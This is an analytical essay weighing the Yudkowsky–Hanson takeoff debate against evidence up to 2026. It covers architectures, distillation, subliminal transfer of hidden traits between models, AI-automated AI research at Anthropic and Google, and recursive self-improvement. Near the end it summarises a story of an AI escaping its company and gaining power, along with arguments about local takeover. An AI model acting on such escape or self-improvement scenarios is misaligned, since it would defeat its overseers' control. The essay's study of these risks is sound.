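Transformers gain more from extra computing power than LSTMs do, which fits Yudkowsky's view that extra computing power does little for a poor algorithm. But the same result counts against the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. A small project gains much less from the best designs and, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, might not recognize them, because their advantage is modest at small scales.

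It also affects economists' growth models of self-improvement, which usually assume that a better algorithm multiplies the value of whatever computing power a company has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this assumption is wrong if progress mainly helps large training runs. A leap in algorithms would then not have its full effect until the company had accumulated enough computing power to use it.

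### How much computing power it took

Yudkowsky thought a 1996 desktop computer might be enough for a human-level mind. A fast one could do perhaps 200 million arithmetic operations a second. The table shows how long such a computer would have needed to train some later systems.

| System | Operations used in training | Time on a 1996 desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Notable language model in 2023, on the trend used by Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3 × 10²² | 2 million years |
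| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10²² | 10 million years |
| Largest language models by 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | More than 15 billion years |

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. A fairly small language model, with seven billion adjustable numbers, needs about 14 billion operations to produce each word or piece of a word. The desktop could do that in a little over a minute if the model fit in its memory, but the model would need about a hundred times as much memory as such a computer usually had.

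His estimate could still be right, but the record counts against his expectation that AI would be mostly about algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms had become a little over four orders of magnitude more efficient. Over about the same period, the computing power used for training grew by seven orders of magnitude.

### Is web text raw data or content?

The web pages used to train language models fit both Hanson's "human content heritage" and the "huge pool of e-data" from which Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn (p. 403), so each man can cite the models' success as evidence for his view.

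Yudkowsky counted a chess program's database of games as raw data, and by that standard web text is raw data too. A language model starts with random parameters and has to learn grammar, facts and arithmetic from the text. Training one looks a lot like feeding raw data into the right architecture, the method Hanson had called "pure fantasy".

Hanson can answer that a web page is very different from a recording of the weather, because the page's author has already decided what is important, named it and explained how it works. In a related exchange, Yudkowsky asked whether a growing child receives raw data or data that its parents have processed (pp. 341–342). Hanson said that children do get raw data, but that adults also direct their attention to useful patterns and "just tell them lots of stuff". On this view, a great many people have told things to a model trained on the web.

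The work of preparing the training text also supports Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* mentions that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, listed more authors for its section on data (18) than for its section on architecture. But chemists also purify raw materials that could be replaced, so careful preparation doesn't show that the text is irreplaceable.

Apart from the disagreement about words, an experiment could test how much ability an AI would lose without human writing and whether a better design could make up for the loss. At the Jane Street debate in 2011, Hanson imagined people with better-designed brains living in a forest, cut off from everyone else (p. 449). He expected ordinary people to outcompete them because of everything society had accumulated. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more (p. 448).

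An AI version would compare an older network trained on human text with a newer one trained only on recordings of the physical world and on its own experiments, using the same amount of computing power for each. The test might be to predict how an unfamiliar machine will behave or to design a device that works, since an exam in English would favor the network trained on text. A win for the newer network would support Yudkowsky. If the older one stayed ahead even after the newer one had received much more computing power, that would support Hanson. In Go, the newer design without human examples beat the older one 100 games to 0. The experiments on language models don't include this comparison, because every model in them learned from human text.

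A cheaper test would remove a single subject, such as calculus, from the training text and measure how much extra computing a model needs before it can solve problems that require that subject. If doubling the computing makes up for the loss, inheriting calculus is only a convenience, but if even a thousand times as much isn't enough, the model depends heavily on what people had already worked out. Removing calculus completely would be hard, because traces of it turn up in physics, engineering and economics.

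## Observational evidence: how AI systems have been built and shared

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff relied on how incompatible AI designs were in 2008, whereas Hanson expected them to converge. The record since then favors Hanson on this point, although some barriers between models remain and the leading companies have become more secretive. (Page numbers refer to the ebook of Yudkowsky and Hanson.)

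### Common designs

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka found GPT-2 (2019) surprisingly similar in structure to models released five or six years later, such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. Developers have changed how the network tracks word order and replaced some of its mathematical functions, but have kept the overall design.

Most developers of large models have also adopted a design called a mixture of experts. The network contains many small sub-networks, the "experts", and selects a few of them to process each piece of text. This lets a company build a very large network without paying to run all of it at once. Figures in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) show how four developers used this design in different proportions.

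| Model | Developer | Experts | Chosen at a time | Share of parameters in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B (2024) | Mistral | 8 | 2 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Alibaba | 128 | 8 | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI | 128 | 4 | 4% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 384 | 8 | 3% |

Designs for attention, the part of a transformer that uses information from earlier words, vary more. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of comparing every word with every earlier one. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists how eleven leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, address this problem as of 22 September 2026. Some layers use only nearby words, others keep a running summary, and others select the earlier words most likely to matter. All eleven can still look up individual earlier words.

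Developers also combine one another's solutions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses its own running-summary layers with a compressed form of attention that DeepSeek invented. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, uses Moonshot's running-summary layers and DeepSeek's method of picking out words. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, Zhipu had already built that method into GLM-5 in February 2026, less than five months after DeepSeek released it.

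A company can take a part from a competitor's design and fit it into its own, which is very close to what Hanson meant by modular improvement. In 2008 Yudkowsky observed that only a few algorithms came into general use (p. 281).

Developers share tools as well. For *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), for example, Nief, Fu and colleagues used the same free software to train models from Alibaba and Google. A researcher who learns to work with one company's model can usually work with another's.

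### What companies keep secret

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because the leading American companies publish much less about their best systems. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore can't check how far the details of the strongest models have converged.

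In his comments on Hanson's list of competitive factors, Yudkowsky had suggested that competitors would share less if they cared mainly about "being the first to reach the Holy Grail" (p. 16). Hanson's forecast of convergence has held up better than any assumption that convergence would bring openness.

However, secrets have not lasted long. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but hid most of the details. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many of the same tests, and published its parameters and a description of its training. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, so a company that kept even the existence of such a model secret would help its rivals less.

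### Passing on what a model has learned

The ready-made learned content that Yudkowsky couldn't find in 2008 (p. 278) is now easy to get. A developer can download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, or train it a little further. A popular fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can correct it with two blocks, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A small firm can therefore make a legal assistant without first training a network to handle English.

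Developers can also join networks of different kinds. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* mentions that adapting a language model to handle images is not very difficult. In 2023 the makers of LLaVA connected an image network from OpenAI to a language model based on one from Meta. They first trained a single matrix to turn the image network's output into the form the language model uses for words, then fine-tuned the language model on questions about pictures. They did not have to train either network from scratch. This goes beyond the exception Yudkowsky had allowed, which covered only AIs of a single design.

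Distillation passes on learned content by training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the student learns from text the teacher has generated. In a richer form, it learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. After "The bird built its", for example, the teacher might assign 90% to "nest" and 6% to "home". A text would contain only one of those words, but the probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. These probabilities are closer than ordinary text to what Yudkowsky called cognitive content.

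The richer form works best when both models divide text into the same pieces. When Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distilled between model families in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they used only the pieces on which the two systems agreed. Shared standards make this kind of transfer easier, as Hanson would have expected.

An AI model can learn from another model's text without any such agreement, or even permission from the other model's owner. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fake accounts to collect millions of its model's answers for training. A company that sells access to its AI also gives competitors a way to copy some of what the AI has learned.

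Developers can also merge two models by combining their parameters. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in a base model. Training one copy on law raises it to 0.54, and training another on chemistry lowers it to 0.48. Adding both changes to the base gives 0.52. Doing this for every parameter sometimes produces a model with both skills.

Merging usually fails if the two models did not start from the same base model. The five-hundredth unit in one network might respond to fruit and the five-hundredth unit in the other to commas, so averaging their weights would not produce a useful unit. Yudkowsky's example of two AIs that form separate concepts of an apple describes this problem well, but it describes distillation less well, because the student can learn from the teacher's outputs about apples without copying how the teacher stores the concept.

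### Whether separate models form compatible concepts

Two networks might still organize their concepts similarly enough for a third program to translate between them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. An encoder gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings, but different encoders usually give quite different lists to the same passage.

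Jha and colleagues trained a translator for each pair of encoders, using a million embeddings from each encoder. The two sets came from different passages, so the training data never included both encoders' embeddings of the same passage. They trained the translator to produce embeddings that resembled the other encoder's real output, kept similar passages close together, and returned to the original when translated back.

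They then tested each translator on sets of 8,192 new passages. Three of the five encoders derived from BERT, a Google model, and their embeddings could be matched almost perfectly without a translator, so the other pairs are a fairer test. For those pairs, matches were no better than chance without translation, but the translated embedding was closest to the correct passage 82–100% of the time.

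The translators did much worse on medical records, which they had not been trained on. They found the right record 60% of the time for one pair of encoders but only 1% for another. Training was also unreliable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. The experiment is strong evidence that separate encoders can organize ordinary text in compatible ways. But an embedding summarizes what a passage is about, and translating it is much easier than transferring the ability to write software or prove a theorem.

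The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the proposal that all capable networks are converging on a single representation of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because they have more layers to compare. They measured this effect by shuffling the data so that one network's representation of an item was no longer matched with the other's representation of the same item. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks were still similar in which items they placed close together. Two networks might both place apples next to pears, for example, but differ in how far they place both from hammers.

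Similar designs also account for some of the resemblance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.61 between trained language models and 0.86 between untrained ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained models were alike because they were all transformers, and training then pushed them apart. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that convergence between models depends on their architecture. These results make compatible concepts seem less like a law of nature than a benefit of common standards and training text, which an AI with a truly new design might not share.

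### Hidden traits and shared ancestry

Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a clearer example of the barrier between differently built models in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student developed the same preference when both models came from the same base model, but mostly did not when their base models differed.

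Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting point. If a student begins with nearly the same parameters as its teacher, a small training step that makes the numbers it generates more like the teacher's also tends to move its parameters toward the teacher's, including those behind the preference for owls. The same step doesn't have this effect on a student that starts with different parameters.

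Later experiments have mostly confirmed that shared ancestry helps a great deal, but their results conflict on whether it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, which the teacher passed on through answers to unrelated instructions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test with a million lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models, varying what they had in common with their teachers.

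| Study | What the teacher passed on | Student with the same base model | Student with a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Owls* | Skill at counting letters | Accuracy rose from about 27% to 60% | 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | A love of cats | Named cats in 57–80% of answers | Named cats in a few percent of answers |
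| Tang and colleagues | A love of some animal | Typical rise of 35 percentage points | Typical rise of 2.5 points |

The figures from Tang and colleagues cover only students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control, which happened in 97% of runs with the same model and 14% with a different architecture. The real gap is therefore even wider than the table shows. The effect is also fragile, since Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they retrained all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did, however, produce it by full retraining in a small model.

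These results partly support Yudkowsky. Part of what a model has learned is tied to how it happens to store information, and another model can't easily pick that part up. But lists of numbers are a very poor way to teach anything. Tang and colleagues mention two other groups that used ordinary prose to pass preferences between different families of models, even after removing explicit references to the preference.

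Yudkowsky said that separate minds would need a special language for sharing knowledge. Language models already have one in human language, which they all learned from their training text. A model can pass anything it can put into words to a model with a different design.

### General models and specialists

Yudkowsky had predicted that an AI able to replace a person in a job like biological research could also learn many other jobs (pp. 275–278), but he made an exception for narrow programs like Deep Blue.

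AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, fits the exception. It does one part of a biologist's work far better than any biologist, but it can't propose a hypothesis or plan an experiment. Specialized systems like this remain useful for data such as protein structures and weather measurements.

Specialized and general systems can be compared more directly in mathematics. In 2024 two specialized DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard working from the ordinary text. In 2026 companies sell the same general-purpose models for programming, translation, legal drafting and research. Developers often specialize a model for one job, but they usually start with a general one.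 The "experts" inside a mixture-of-experts model are parts of one network and needn't correspond to subjects such as law or biology, so they aren't specialists in Yudkowsky's sense.

So far this supports Yudkowsky's prediction. How much it counts against Hanson depends on whether he really expected an economy of specialized AIs. When Hanson answered Yudkowsky's summary on 6 December, he quoted the parts about trade and shared growth but left out the part about specialists (p. 340). He gave his own picture the next day without saying whether the AIs would be specialized (p. 355). Hanson clearly held the view about sharing, but the specialists seem to have been mostly Yudkowsky's guess, which weakens Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that Hanson's view ruled out something like GPT-3.

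Hanson later moved closer to that guess. AI Impacts records his view that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones. The success of general-purpose models counts somewhat against this view. But such a model may contain thousands of narrow skills, and it often uses outside programs such as calculators and search engines, so Hanson could still describe it as a collection of tools.

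### Brain emulation

Hanson's guess that emulations would come before other human-level AI now looks very unlikely. Researchers have no working emulation of a human brain, or even of a mouse's. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a simple simulation based on it reproduced some of the fly's responses to taste. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

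The largest detailed maps of mammal brains cover about a cubic millimeter. In 2025 a large collaboration published one that covers roughly a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. A similar map of human tissue, published in 2024, took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, so mapping it this way would take over a trillion gigabytes. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as how strongly each connection affects the next neuron and how the connection changes with learning.

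Hanson's estimate that emulation would take two to six decades, which means between 2028 and 2068, may still prove right. He expected emulation to arrive before AI because he accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success in AI was many decades off (p. 26). He misjudged the speed of AI, a mistake he could have made whatever he believed about architecture and content.

### The spread of ability among developers

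No single project led the others by a wide margin in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the top, and the best open-weight models were some months behind. A September list of leading open-weight models included recent ones from Xiaomi, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Companies also have unreleased models, so one could be further ahead than it appears.

This is the pattern Hanson expected, but it doesn't rule out a later local takeoff. Yudkowsky expected people to do most of the research until the steep rise began. Their discoveries spread because people publish papers, change jobs and study what their competitors sell. If an AI made the discoveries inside one company, the company could keep that AI off the market. Rivals would then be unable to train on its answers and would have fewer researchers to hire away.

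Faster research would also make the same delay matter more. Suppose rivals need four months to copy each advance. If AI made the leader's research eight times as fast, the leader would make 32 months of progress at the old pace in that time. The rivals' own AIs might shorten the delay, though, especially if all the companies still used similar designs.

Yudkowsky expected gains to stay within one project mainly because different AI systems would have incompatible designs, and that reason has become much weaker. A company that pulled far ahead would now have to rely on secrecy, speed or more computing power to stay ahead.

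## Observational evidence: AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky expected a foom to start no later than when an AI could do AI theory, and probably well before (pp. 267–268 and 403 of his ebook with Hanson). For years no AI came close to doing so, but by 2026 the leading companies were using their own models for much of their research, and outside groups had begun to measure how much difference this made.

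AI can contribute to AI research by writing the code for an experiment that a person has designed, or by choosing which experiment to run. It might also redesign its successor without help from people. None of these guarantees faster progress overall, because the rest of the work may take as long as before.

### Writing code

The evidence is strongest for coding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder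 tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so if the estimate is 27 hours, the true figure could be 12 or 62.

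Models also do much worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI's and Google's own projects. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on whether the companies count a finished task as METR does, but the gap is too large for differences in counting to explain all of it.

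AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026. But according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

### Choosing what to try

A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The eight problems included selecting training text and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems with the same coding AI, and kept the best human attempt on each problem.

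They scored models by how efficiently each model used the chip. If the best expert needs 20 hours to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

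The quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took to reach, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Reaching an expert's result in half the time would speed up research, but to far surpass people, an AI must also get better results.

Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI check 540 of the models' submissions for originality. Most followed a standard recipe or combined published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no such component either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

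Each problem also came with a quick and accurate way to score an attempt, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. Models were also worse than people at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The best experts measured how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

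*TasteVal* supplies the problem, so it can't show whether an AI can pick problems worth working on. Results on that skill are less impressive. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers would agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

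METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Companies can train a model to write better code by rewarding programs that work, but nobody can score a choice of research direction until years later.

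### Overall progress at Anthropic and Google

METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they compared scores on an index of many benchmarks before and after October 2025, and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

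METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the guess largely on trust.

The acceleration may also be confined to tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

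It matters for the foom debate whether Anthropic's progress jumped once, like that of Yudkowsky's compiler, or is still speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledged that the public models alone fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. He thought that the unreleased models in METR's data ruled this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump with Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before fit the data quite well. Both readings rely on roughly a year of scores from one company.

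In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own, although AI was writing most of its code. Its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the unusually high score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents control part of the computing power Google uses to develop the next Gemini models.

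Both statements can be true. New ideas get harder to find, so a company needs more research effort to keep the same pace. If AI supplies the extra effort, it can be a major factor in progress that hasn't sped up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change since October. An executive also has more reason to sound impressive in an interview than in a safety report.

### How much faster the researchers must be

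Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a company whose progress has doubled must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more chips, and AI has so far sped up mainly software progress. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, then to double the total from two units to four without buying chips any faster, the company needs three units from software.

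Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, tripling the output of software research with the same chips takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allowed for uncertainty and put the range at four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

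Her calculation shows how Yudkowsky and Hanson could each feel vindicated. AI that makes researchers ten times as productive is remarkable, but a company gets only a doubling from it because the rest of the process holds it back. Hanson criticized Yudkowsky's equations for leaving out this kind of drag.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that if AI labor has already doubled the pace, the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would stop self-improvement must be wrong. He thought a shortage might still become a constraint later. He became much more confident that AI will soon take over AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

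### Has an AI learned to do AI theory?

Yudkowsky suggested testing whether the AI could rewrite the standard AI textbook. Taken literally, this is no longer much of a test, since a language model can draft a new edition from published research. If rewriting means improving the theory in the book, it is less clear whether models can do it. They can carry out a research project they are given, and they choose experiments well when they can measure success, but they have not shown comparable judgment about what to study.

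The condition also matters because Yudkowsky expected an AI to redesign itself, and the evidence for this is weakest. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet do major work on the core of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon. People still set the goals and approve the big training runs. In 2026, the system that improves itself is a company, which includes staff, chips and data as well as the AI.

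Anthropic's safety policy sets a lower threshold. It is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report, which called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra thought the company had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But a company could meet that threshold with an AI that is only an excellent assistant, so passing it would not show that Yudkowsky's condition holds.

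The condition is therefore partly met. The two years that Yudkowsky allowed for a foom would end in October 2027 if they began in October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up. If they begin only once AI leads the research, they haven't started yet. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

Yudkowsky expected a foom to start considerably before an AI could do AI theory. Models now do a large share of the research at one AI company, but so far the company moves only about twice as fast. This counts somewhat against his expectation, though it is too early to say that a foom is overdue.

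### Telling a smooth rise from a runaway

Of the paths Yudkowsky considered in 2008, the record up to December 2026 looks most like the smooth one, in which researchers steadily improve an AI. He thought this could happen up to average human ability, but not beyond the smartest people. AI has now reached the range between those two levels. On *TasteVal*, the best model is more efficient than the best expert who tried each problem, but models still trail ordinary researchers on questions of judgment.

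A year of faster progress can't show whether the pace will hold steady or keep increasing. Suppose two companies both double their pace of progress and stay at that pace for a year. The first company never speeds up again, so it takes three years to make the progress that would have taken six at the old pace. The second company's pace doubles again after the first year, again six months later, and again three months after that. It makes the same six years of progress in 21 months, and the next two years' worth in six weeks.

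The table lists what would help to tell them apart.

| What to watch | Late 2026 | Sign of a runaway | Sign that none is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | About doubled at Anthropic, no significant change at Google | It doubles again and again, sooner each time | It stays level for years although AI does nearly all the research |
| People's role | They steer most of the important work | Progress speeds up further after they step back | Progress slows whenever they step back |
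| Quality of AI's research results | Doubles every 14.6 months on *TasteVal* | The doubling time shrinks | Results level off near those of the best people |
| Computing power | METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic | Progress speeds up on the same chips | More AI researchers add little until the company buys more chips |

A steady pace of AI research would be good evidence against a foom only once AI was doing nearly all the work. While people still do part of it, their speed limits the overall pace, and Yudkowsky could say that the self-improvement loop isn't closed yet. A rise in pace while people are handing over their work is weaker evidence for a foom than it seems, because each task can be automated only once. That speed-up would end when no tasks were left, unless the AIs kept improving one another.

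Jaffe and Sherburn entered their results into a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. Its original estimate was a 51% chance that better choices of experiment alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating. With the three-month doubling time, the estimate rose to 88%. They called this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill on small, tidy problems carries over to the largest training runs.

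### Whether the gains stay in one company

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This supports part of each man's position. Anthropic evidently believes that competitors could use its methods, as Hanson expected of firms with similar designs, but it also withholds them, as Yudkowsky expected of firms in a race.

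Still, any competitor can now read in the assessment that a company roughly doubled its pace, probably with the help of its own AI, and can decide to spend more on the same approach. Employees who change jobs also take their knowledge with them, though not the chips or the unreleased models.

Competitors can also buy access to much of this ability. Claude Opus 5.5 was on public sale when an outside group found that it chose experiments more efficiently than experts. The trend also involves more than one company, since the faster growth on *TasteVal* began with an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model has the best score. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, nobody outside the project could buy access to the AI.

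The best models may not have been released, however. METR's data included several unreleased models. dprkay took two of them to be other versions of models Anthropic had released, and calculated that they differed from the public versions by only about three weeks of progress. That would be a small secret lead, but the estimate doesn't cover Anthropic's strongest unreleased model.

The contrast between Anthropic and Google is the best sign that gains might stay local. If one company doubled its pace while the other saw no significant change, the benefits of AI research had not spread evenly by October. But the two companies used different indexes, and when METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration never happened, or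 that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson since the rise of language models

Yudkowsky's warnings no longer depend on a foom coming first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its company and gains a great deal of power before it makes itself much smarter. A smooth rise in AI capability would therefore not reassure him, even if it showed he had been wrong about the speed of takeoff.

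Hanson still objected to the local scenario in his March 2023 post "AI Risk, Again". He argued that it requires several unlikely things to happen together. One AI has to find a way of improving itself that works far better than anyone else's and keeps working over an enormous range. Its owners have to miss this or fail to react, and its goals have to change so much that it becomes willing to kill people.

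The 2026 measurements bear on the first two of these assumptions. AI now helps to improve AI, but several companies are using it in much the same way. The companies are also watching for an acceleration, although Anthropic's public estimate of it in August was lower than METR's later one.
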